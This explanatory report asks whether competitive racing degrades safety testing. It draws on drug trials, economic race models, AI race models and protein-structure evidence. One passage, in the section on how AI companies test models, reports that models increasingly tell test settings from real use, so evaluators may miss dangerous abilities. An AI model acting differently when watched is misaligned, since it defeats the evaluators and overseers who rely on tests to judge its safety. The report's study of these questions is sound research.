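# Does competitive racing degrade safety testing? Evidence from drug development and what it implies for AI labs

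## How drugs and AI models are tested before release

Safety testing is the work a developer does before release to find out what harm a product may cause. It takes time, which is a disadvantage in a race, where two or more developers work at once on close substitutes and finishing first earns more than finishing later. While one company tests, a rival may finish first and reduce the value of its product. Economists call this preemption. The drug industry offers the largest body of evidence on whether companies respond by testing less, or less well.

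People who study the risks of AI ask whether competition weakens safety testing at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The record of testing at those companies is short, and much of it is private. Drug companies also compete to be first with similar products, but they have a long public record of trials, approval dates, label warnings and withdrawals. Researchers can use it to compare what happened to patients years later, for drugs that had close rivals and drugs that had none. The comparison with AI is limited because a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell its product, while an AI company mostly does not, at least formally.

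### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people in the United States, the company files an Investigational New Drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, plans for the proposed trials and data from any earlier human research. FDA reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or to impose a "clinical hold", though holds are rare. The trials then run in phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for these phases.

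| Phase | People | Length | What researchers can learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, less common side effects | 25–30% |
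| IV (after approval) | Several thousand patients | Varies | Harms that earlier trials missed | – |

Multiplying the shares gives a sense of the attrition: of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, six or seven come through Phase III.

Phase III supplies most of the safety data and usually includes the pivotal trials, on which regulators base their approval decisions. The FDA offers advice on trial design, but companies need not take it, and the agency says it allows "wide latitude" as long as a trial protects its participants and meets federal standards. Companies choose the number of patients, the length of follow-up and the outcome to measure, so trial design is one place where competition could affect testing.

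If its trials succeed, a company applies for approval. According to *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022), the standard FDA review takes ten months, or six for drugs that the agency expects to improve significantly on existing treatments.

The FDA has recently changed how much evidence it wants before approving a drug. For decades it interpreted a law from the early 1960s as requiring at least two pivotal trials, the second to check that the first result was not a fluke. From the 1990s it increasingly accepted one trial for rare or fatal diseases, and AP (2026) reported that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drug approvals in each of the last five years were based on a single study. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, extended this to drugs in general. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for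 FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists what can support the single trial, including animal models and information from other drugs of the same class. Under draft guidance issued in July, a company that runs one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the supporting evidence is strong, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The debate over one trial or two is mostly about proving benefit, but a second trial also puts more people on the drug, so dropping it makes rare harms harder to detect unless the remaining trial is enlarged.

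### Why rare and slow harms surface after sale

Suppose a drug destroys the liver of 1 in every 1,000 people who take it. Each person has a 0.999 chance of escaping. The chance that 3,000 people all escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 0.05, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A trial needs about 3*n* people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in *n* people. Statisticians call this the rule of three. BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017) uses the same example.

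The rule applies only if all 3,000 people take the drug. If half of them receive a placebo, the chance of seeing a case drops to about 78%. It drops to 26% if only 300 people take the drug, the low end of Phase III, or if 3,000 take it but the harm strikes 1 in 10,000. Even one case may tell doctors little. The rule assumes that the harm never occurs without the drug, which is nearly true of some rare liver and blood disorders but untrue of heart attacks. To show that a drug causes extra heart attacks, researchers need a comparison group and far more patients to detect a rise above the ordinary rate.

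Regulators have built these limits into their standards. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) is an international guideline, drafted for Europe, Japan and the United States, on drugs that people take for long periods for conditions that do not threaten life. The expected total is about 1,500 people on the drug, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline states that trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. It also notes that if none of the 100 patients suffers a serious harm in the year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3%, which follows from the rule of three. Such a programme could miss a harm that begins only in the second year of treatment.

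The FDA sometimes asks for larger studies. When Cempra sought approval for solithromycin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, the agency recommended that it consider a study of about 9,000 patients, enough to rule out serious liver injury at a rate of 1 in 3,000. The statistics blog *On Biostatistics* (2017) called a study that large unusual to request before marketing and certainly not feasible for this kind of drug.

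So the largest test of a drug begins when doctors start to prescribe it. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on safety monitoring notes that soon after launch, many more people may take a new drug than took it in the trials, and in different settings. For example, the GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines, were already on sale when the FDA warned of a rare eye condition in people who use them, as RAPS's *This Week*, a regulatory affairs newsletter, reported. A late discovery like this is therefore poor evidence by itself that a company hurried.

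### Measuring the quality of testing

No database records how well companies test their drugs, so researchers studying whether racing degrades testing have to look for shorter trials, weaker endpoints or more withdrawals for safety reasons. Each of these can be misleading as a sign of worse testing.

Trial length is the easiest aspect of testing to observe, but a trial may be short because patients enrolled quickly or because someone designed it well. Chandra and colleagues studied the Breakthrough Therapy Designation, a programme created by Congress in 2012 in which senior FDA staff give companies intensive advice on trial design. They compared designated drugs with statistically similar drugs from before the programme, and adjusted for the change over the same period among drugs without the designation. The programme cut time in clinical development by 23%, yet designated drugs had no more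 reported adverse events per patient than the matched drugs. Chandra and colleagues could count only reported harms, and one of the four worked at the FDA, but their result is still evidence against treating a short trial as a bad one.

An endpoint is the outcome that researchers measure in a trial to judge whether a drug works. Some endpoints matter to patients directly, such as survival or pain relief. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, is a substitute for measuring how patients feel, function or survive. In HIV trials, researchers can measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to become severely ill or die, which allows smaller or shorter trials. Under its accelerated approval pathway, the FDA approves drugs based on endpoints of this kind and expects a later trial to confirm the benefit. How well a surrogate predicts the real outcome varies by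 disease, so counting every surrogate as a weak endpoint will underrate some sensible trials. Endpoints concern benefit more than harm, but they affect safety testing because a trial that uses a surrogate can expose fewer people to the drug. For this reason, the 1995 FDA guideline includes reliance on a surrogate among the situations that may call for a larger safety database.

A safety withdrawal is the removal of an approved drug from the market because of harm it causes. Of the available measures, it is the closest to what the public fears and the hardest to use statistically. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. For products launched after 1960, the median time from launch to first withdrawal was ten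 years, so the record for recent drugs is always incomplete. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Some of that gap may reflect where companies sold the drugs, but much of it must come from differences between regulators. For 71% of the products, the best evidence behind the withdrawal was case reports. The number of withdrawals therefore depends on how alert doctors are and how cautious officials are, as well as on the quality of the original testing.

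Because withdrawals are so few, researchers often also count boxed warnings, the strongest safety warnings on US drug labels. But a company that tests thoroughly may find a harm before approval and launch its drug with a boxed warning, while a careless competitor's drug may go years without one.

### How AI companies test a model

A frontier AI model is one at least as capable as the most advanced models available. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing such a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. For example, evaluators might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or how well it can break into computer systems. The results are often inconclusive. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies that tested new models in 2025 could not rule out that the models would give meaningful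 help with biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

An AI company's own staff do much of the testing, under rules the company has written. Twelve companies published or updated such rules, known as safety frameworks, in 2025. Governments also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its evaluators can see the model's underlying abilities. All five major US labs take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

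Nothing in this process corresponds to Phases I to III. No common rule fixes how many tests a model must undergo or how long they must last. The developer sets the testing window, the time between evaluators getting access to a model and its release, and press reports describe it as shrinking. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy.

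Formally, the developer decides when to release an AI model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, provides for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

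On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the step as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration, which cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank is a fierce critic of the administration, but its account of the sequence of events agrees with the others.

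It remains unclear what tests an AI model must pass. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage of models as unknown. Drug companies, by contrast, face a published testing floor, a minimum that a product must pass before sale whatever rivals do.

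### A rival, a clock and a regulator

Companies may cut testing short for reasons unrelated to racing. For example, a drug's patent usually runs during its trials, so each extra month of testing costs the company a month of protected sales, even if it has no competitors. The FDA's own target dates for deciding on applications also put pressure on its reviewers, however many companies are developing drugs for the same disease.

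A regulator can also decide to accept less evidence, as in the move from two pivotal trials to one. Another such decision came in June 2026, when the FDA told companies that some of them had been submitting more manufacturing data than they needed before Phase I. The FDA estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies can save 6 to 12 months by supplying only what that phase requires. Even without competition from a rival, a drug developed under the new rules may reach patients sooner, and on less evidence, than one developed five years earlier. It may be no less safe if the omitted data were unnecessary.

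Pressure from a rival is harder to isolate because it tends to come with the other pressures. A serious disease with no good treatment attracts several companies at once, and the FDA also speeds up its review and accepts surrogate endpoints for such diseases. Smaller trials in crowded fields may therefore reflect the agency's flexibility rather than competition. To separate the two, researchers need to compare drugs that faced the same standard of evidence and the same review timeline but differed in how close their rivals were. Many commonly cited studies on racing, including some of the best known, don't make this comparison.

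## What models of races predict about testing

An economist can add a rival to a model while holding the patent, the regulator and the disease fixed, which is rarely possible with the drug industry's records. Most models of racing assume that longer testing makes a product better, or at least better understood, but risks letting a rival launch first.

### When a developer stops testing

Let *m* be the time a developer spends testing and *Q(m)* the quality of the result, as a share of the best that any amount of testing could achieve. Quality rises with *m* but at a slowing pace, because early testing finds the most common problems. Money earned later is also worth less than money earned now. If *r* is the discount rate, a developer with no rival chooses the *m* that maximises

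e^(−rm) × Q(m).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping rule

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r.

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more testing. The developer keeps testing while this gain exceeds the discount rate and stops when the two are equal.

Now suppose a rival may finish at any moment. Let *h* be the hazard of preemption, the rate per year at which the rival finishes if it has not finished already. If *h* is constant, the chance that the rival is still at work at time *m* is e^(−hm). When the loser gets nothing, the developer maximises e^(−rm) × e^(−hm) × Q(m), and the rule becomes

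Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + h.

A preemption hazard of 0.4 therefore has the same effect on testing as adding 0.4 to the discount rate.

For example, let Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), with m in years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a two-player race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses a curve of the same shape for the safety gained by waiting. Q′/Q equals 1/(e^m − 1), so the developer stops testing at m = ln(1 + 1/(r + h)). With a discount rate of 0.1 and no rival, testing lasts ln 11, or about 2.4 years, and quality is 0.91. A rival with a hazard of 0.4 cuts testing to ln 3, or about 1.1 years, and quality to 0.67.

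The size of the prize appears nowhere in the rule. Doubling it doubles both the gain from another month of testing and the loss from being beaten, so the best stopping time stays the same. What matters is how the prize is divided. If *S(m)* is the share that a developer can expect after testing for time *m*, the general rule is

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r − S′(m)/S(m).

In a winner-take-all race, S(m) = e^(−hm), which again gives r + h. If the loser keeps half the prize, S(m) = ½(1 + e^(−hm)), and the same developer tests for about 1.66 years and reaches a quality of about 0.81. Letting the loser keep half the prize therefore restores more than half of the quality lost to the race. Follow-on drugs do sell, so most drug races are closer to this case than to winner-take-all.

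In the same example, a limited patent term shortens testing even when the developer has no rival. If the patent has 12 years left when testing begins, and the drug earns steady sales until the patent expires and nothing afterwards, the best time to stop testing falls from 2.4 years to about 2.0. Someone who saw only the shorter trial could easily mistake the patent's effect for that of a mild race.

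### What a testing floor changes

Suppose a regulator requires two years of testing. The developer that would have stopped at 1.1 years now tests for two, quality is 0.86, and no increase in *h* can reduce testing below two years. A developer without a rival would choose to test for about five months beyond the requirement, and racing can still eliminate those extra months.

The floor doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. At two years, further testing improves quality by about 16% a year, while discounting and preemption reduce the project's expected value by 50% a year. The developer would gain nearly 3% of that value for each month it could save. It can't save time on the required testing, so the pressure to hurry falls on whatever the floor doesn't cover. For example, if the rule fixes how long each patient takes the drug, a company can still save time by enrolling fewer patients or by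 leaving a dosing study until after approval. Researchers who measured only the length of treatment would then find no effect of competition.

Lowering the minimum testing time affects racing companies most. If the regulator cuts the requirement to 18 months, a company with a close rival immediately shortens its trial to 18 months, while a company with no rival keeps testing for the 2.4 years it would have chosen anyway. The racing company's shorter trial therefore results from both the regulator's decision and the race.

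### Races for scientific priority

So far the hazard has been fixed, but a rival also decides how long to test. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) works out what happens when both sides choose. It studies scientists who compete to publish first, and opens with Charles Darwin, who wanted to give a complete account of natural selection but settled for a sketch of about a dozen pages when he learned in 1858 that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same theory.

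In the model, two researchers each have an idea at a random moment that the other cannot observe. Each decides how long to develop her idea before publishing. Whoever publishes first gets a payoff that depends on how long she developed her idea, and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether she has an active competitor until she has lost.

Bobtcheff and colleagues proved that this race has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither researcher can do better by changing only their own. When ideas arrive at a constant rate, both researchers always wait the same length of time, and the condition for that time reduces to Q′/Q = r + h, where *h* is the rate at which the rival has ideas. In the example above, two drug companies that each find a promising compound at a rate of 0.4 a year would therefore both test for 1.1 years.

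Secrecy keeps the equilibrium from being worse. If both researchers knew they had thought of the idea at the same moment, each would want to publish just before the other, and development time would shrink to zero.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that researchers publish sooner when they have ideas more often, because each has more reason to fear a rival, but wait longer when further work adds value to an idea faster. If one researcher has ideas more often than the other, the one with fewer ideas publishes less mature work, and widening the gap makes that work even less mature. Applied to companies, this predicts that the weaker competitor will test less well, because it faces the greater risk of being beaten.

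The number of competitors is fixed in that model, but in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), scientists decide whether to enter. Each scientist sees how valuable a project could be and chooses how much to invest in getting it started. Investing more raises the probability, *g*, of getting it started. If two scientists both succeed, they start within some period Δ of each other, and the one who finishes second may keep part of the credit.

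In the winner-take-all case, the hazard in the stopping rule becomes g/(Δ(2 − g)). Suppose Δ is 2.5 years. If the rival is certain to start, the hazard is 0.4, and both sides stop at 1.1 years, as before. If the rival has an even chance of starting, the hazard falls to 0.13, and both sides stop at about 1.7 years. The hazard also falls when start dates are further apart or when the loser keeps more of the credit.

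The value of the project still cancels out of the stopping rule, but more valuable projects now draw more investment, so each scientist is more likely to have a rival and stops sooner. The model therefore predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed and the worst executed. Hill and Stein tested this prediction with data on protein structures. They also point to a related model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, in which scientists choose a sample size instead of a finishing time, and competition leads to smaller samples and less reliable results. Choosing a sample size is closer to the decision a drug company faces when a rule fixes the length of treatment but not the number of patients.

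Hill and Stein compare the race with the choice of a planner who cares about the result but not about who gets the credit. The planner stops when Q′/Q = r, as a scientist without a rival would, so all of the shortening caused by racing is a loss to society. This conclusion depends on society being no more impatient than the researcher. Patients with a fatal disease and no treatment lose a great deal from each year of delay. If that loss is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.5, the racing company in the worked example tests for exactly the right time, and the company without a rival tests for too long.

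### Models of AI races

Models of AI races usually add a disaster that ruins the developer along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful team gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

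Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because capability then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

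Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases, in which each team knows its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

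Information makes the race more dangerous here because teams learn when they need to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it cuts nearly all of them when the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

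*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that risk increases with the number of firms. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The result on information depends on teams choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high enough. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Hiding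 new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy therefore has the opposite effect from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The assumption that firms can watch and respond to each other seems closer to how AI companies behave. The motive for restraint is probably weaker in drug races, since a harmful drug rarely ruins the maker's competitors.

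Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the motive to race into parts. Several labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan asks how much hazard another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For *N* labs, that hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

The term *r* is ordinary discounting. The term (N − 1)r arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The last term comes from the contest for commercial leadership, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. In Gan's baseline with three labs, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month. Racing labs then take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a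 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs all followed a rule on research spending that maximised their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

These figures illustrate a scenario rather than estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. That choice largely determines the size of the contest term. The contest's importance also depends on the order in which Gan removes the motives. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average over the two orders falls from 65% to 44%.

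Gan also models an AI version of the testing floor, in which every lab must raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of computing power. Racing labs respond by increasing their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also governed research. Gan draws the same lesson for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by six AI and chip companies in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Restraint by a single lab does little better in the model. If one of the three labs slows to the level of the common rule, the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if the rule bound all three.

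### When competition improves testing

Competition can also slow a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. A firm that waits might not do any extra testing, since the rival's early customers may discover the problems instead.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a stronger case for competition. In its scenario, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency may be fined or its reputation may suffer. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which reduces the cost of accidents and helps it win business from the others. The agencies spend more on safety than they would if they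 maximised their combined profit, because taking business from each other doesn't increase that total.

The supplier may still spend too little on safety, because after bargaining with the agencies it keeps only part of the value its safety work creates. Stronger competition can even lower total safety spending by reducing the profits that fund it. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and no agency in it gains by being first.

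That last assumption explains much of the difference from the racing models. In the general stopping rule, a rival shortens testing when the expected share *S(m)* falls with time, because the rival has already taken the market by the time a late developer arrives. If buyers can recognise the better product and switch to it, *S(m)* may rise with time instead. Competition then lengthens testing, provided that another month of testing wins more sales from the rival than the delay loses.

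Buyers of a new drug can't see harms that the trials were too small or too short to find, so competing for buyers gives companies little reason to look for those harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, says regulation, liability and cautious buyers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom, and argues that AI customers struggle to judge safety.

Liability can make poor testing expensive for a company even when buyers don't notice it at the time of sale. If the winner in the winner-take-all example had to pay damages equal to its shortfall in quality, 1 − Q(m), it would test for ln 6, or about 1.8 years, instead of 1.1. With the same liability and no rival, it would test for ln 22, or about 3.1 years, so the race still shortens testing, though from a longer baseline. Liability has this effect only if injured people can trace the harm to the product and the company can afford to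 pay. A rare liver failure may be traced to a drug, but a small rise in heart attacks would not be, and no company could pay for the catastrophes in the models of AI races.

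## Experiments on racing, and a field where quality can be measured

In the racing models, people finish a competitive project sooner and do it less well. Testing this requires a measure of how well people did the work, which nobody records for drug trials. Hill and Stein found one in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists compete to publish first, and they deposit the structures they find in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes standard quality scores for each one.

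### Scoring a protein structure

To find a protein's shape, a scientist grows crystals of it, exposes them to X-rays and records the pattern of scattered rays. The scientist then builds a model of the protein's atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern well enough. Taking more time helps at both stages, because larger and more regular crystals give sharper patterns, and more rounds of adjustment give a closer fit.

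Hill and Stein combined three scores. Resolution is the smallest distance the X-ray data can distinguish. R-free measures how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data the scientist held back while building it. The third score is the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at unrealistic angles in the model. Staff and software at the archive calculate or check all three, so scientists can't inflate them. The scores measure how well a team did its work, regardless of how important the protein is.

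Hill and Stein measured importance separately and called it a project's "potential". For 20,434 proteins whose structures were new, they predicted how highly each resulting paper would rank in citations over its first three years. The prediction used only facts available before the work began, such as the species, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. It explains about 18% of the variation in papers' actual rank.

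The researchers counted two teams as racing if the second had deposited a near-identical structure before the first team's became public. About 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories were in such races. The count misses rivals who had not yet deposited a structure by then. They measured a project's length from the X-ray session to the deposit. This leaves out growing the crystals, often the slowest step, so they treat their results on time more cautiously than those on quality.

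A protein at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6% chance of being in a race, and one at the 90th percentile was 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in one. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a low-potential protein and about two and a half months less to finish a high-potential one. The high-potential structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter. In *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Clancy considers the effect on time moderate, since racing doesn't cut projects from 1.9 years to something like six months. The loss of quality looks large for finishing ten weeks sooner, but scientists may also have hurried while growing their crystals, or the high-potential proteins may have been harder to solve.

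### Haste or difficulty

Hill and Stein controlled for the size of each molecule, since large proteins are usually harder to crystallise and model. Adding size tripled the share of variation in quality they could explain, but reduced the quality gap between high- and low-potential proteins by only about a tenth. They also compared projects run by the same scientist, in case careless scientists tend to choose high-potential proteins. Most of the quality gap remained, though the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

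Their best comparison uses publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein shape as possible. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories. The two groups did similar work on low-potential proteins, but a gap opened as potential rose. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on the more important proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them. Difficulty alone would not explain this gap, because it should lower quality equally steeply in both groups as potential rises. The difference between the two trends is more than four months of work and 0.4 standard deviations of quality, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

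| Comparison | Time saved | Quality lost (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential | 2.4 months | 0.7 |
| Same, allowing for protein size | 2.3 months | 0.6 |
| Same, within one scientist's projects | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.5 |
| Same, relative to structural-genomics groups | 4.3 months | 0.4 |
| Human against other proteins | 2 months | 0.2 |

Quality also fell as potential rose in the structural-genomics groups, by about 0.26 standard deviations. Either important proteins are somewhat harder in ways that size doesn't capture, or these groups also care a little about being first. Hill and Stein subtract the whole decline, including any part caused by racing, so they probably understate the effect of racing. On the other hand, structural-genomics groups tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins. If they avoid the most difficult of the important ones,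 the comparison overstates how much other laboratories rushed.

The structural-genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper about it. Their work was at least as good, so judging care by project length would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Trial length can mislead in the same way, because a short drug trial can be well designed.

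The last row of the table uses a different approach, comparing human proteins with similar proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more competition because they have more medical uses, and they are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a recorded race. Scientists finish them about two months sooner and at slightly lower quality. Recorded races cannot be the only cause, because going from no chance of a race to certainty would then shorten projects by more than five years, and they take less than two. A small rise in recorded races probably goes with a much larger rise in the competition that scientists fear, but human proteins may also differ in other ways.

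When Hill and Stein directly compared structures with and without a recorded race, those in races took about five months less but were almost the same quality. They attribute the missing quality effect to noise, because scientists respond to the rivals they expect and the archive shows only some of the rivals who existed. That is plausible, but it means the evidence of lower quality is based on which proteins should attract rivals rather than on observed rivals.

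### Asking scientists what they would do

A survey experiment avoids the problem of difficulty by randomly varying how much competition each scientist imagines. Hill and Stein invited just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete responses. Respondents who imagined a project likely to reach a top journal put the chance of a rival team at 72% on average, compared with 57% among those who imagined one bound for a mid-ranking journal.

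Respondents then imagined being fairly sure either that another team was working on a similar project or that nobody else was. Those who imagined a rival expected to finish and submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who didn't. Respondents also said which of six checks they would make before submitting, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing the computer code. Those who imagined a rival scored 3.4% lower on an index of these checks. The drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, which are probably the slowest checks on the list.

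So respondents facing a rival expected to cut about a third of the time but only a small part of the checking. Some of the saved time may have come from working harder or putting off other projects. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Hill and Stein repeated the survey with 8,237 researchers in ten fields, from ecology to optics. Competition shortened the expected time in every field, and the drop in checking was statistically significant in nine of the eleven estimates. Structural biologists differed mainly in how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals.

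### What it costs to repair rushed work

Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures. Hill and Stein found that the best structures eventually deposited for each protein closed about 75% of the quality gap. On average, the first improvement took 3.1 years to appear and the best version took 4.1.

Repair is expensive because a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improvements since the archive opened in 1971 have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total, assuming about $120,000 per structure. The range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the cost per structure also varies. The upper figures count every repeated structure as a cost of racing. Scientists also solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug binds to it, so the lower figures are more credible.

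The delay can hold up drug development. Designing a drug to fit a protein requires a detailed structure, and a published rule of thumb sets limits for resolution and R-free. About 35% of the new structures from ordinary laboratories missed the resolution limit, and 45% missed the R-free limit. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure doesn't meet these limits.

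Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented some of this waste. A scientist who had crystallised a protein announced it, and others usually left that protein alone. Growing the crystal is the uncertain part, so success is more likely when several teams try. Once one team has a crystal, a rival adds little except pressure to hurry. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

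### Guessing the colour of tiles

Laboratory games are much further from real research, but they let the experimenter add a rival and change nothing else. Tiokhin and Derex (*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, 2019) gave students at Arizona State University a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. Students could uncover one tile per second and had to guess which colour was more common. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. Students without a rival played for 20 minutes, so even they had some reason not to uncover every tile.

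Other students played against a recording of someone who had played alone. If the recorded player had already guessed correctly, the student gained or lost nothing by guessing after that. Whether a student faced a rival depended on whether an unused recording was available, which should have had little to do with how careful that student was.

Competition led students to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing and reduced their accuracy by about seven percentage points. In a second version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before each tile, so they could beat a rival by working faster instead of guessing earlier. They still uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy again fell by about seven points. There was no sign that they solved the problems any faster, although other experiments have found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students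 guessed early because it was an easier way to win than working faster.

The experiment had 260 participants, and the journal approved the hypotheses and planned analysis before data collection began. It is good evidence that a rival can cause people to gather less information. Its main limitation is that the rival was a recording and could not respond. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player does best to hurry against a careful opponent and to take more time against one who guesses after very few tiles, because that opponent will often be wrong. A drug company might similarly gain from taking more time if it expects a careless rival's drug to fail.

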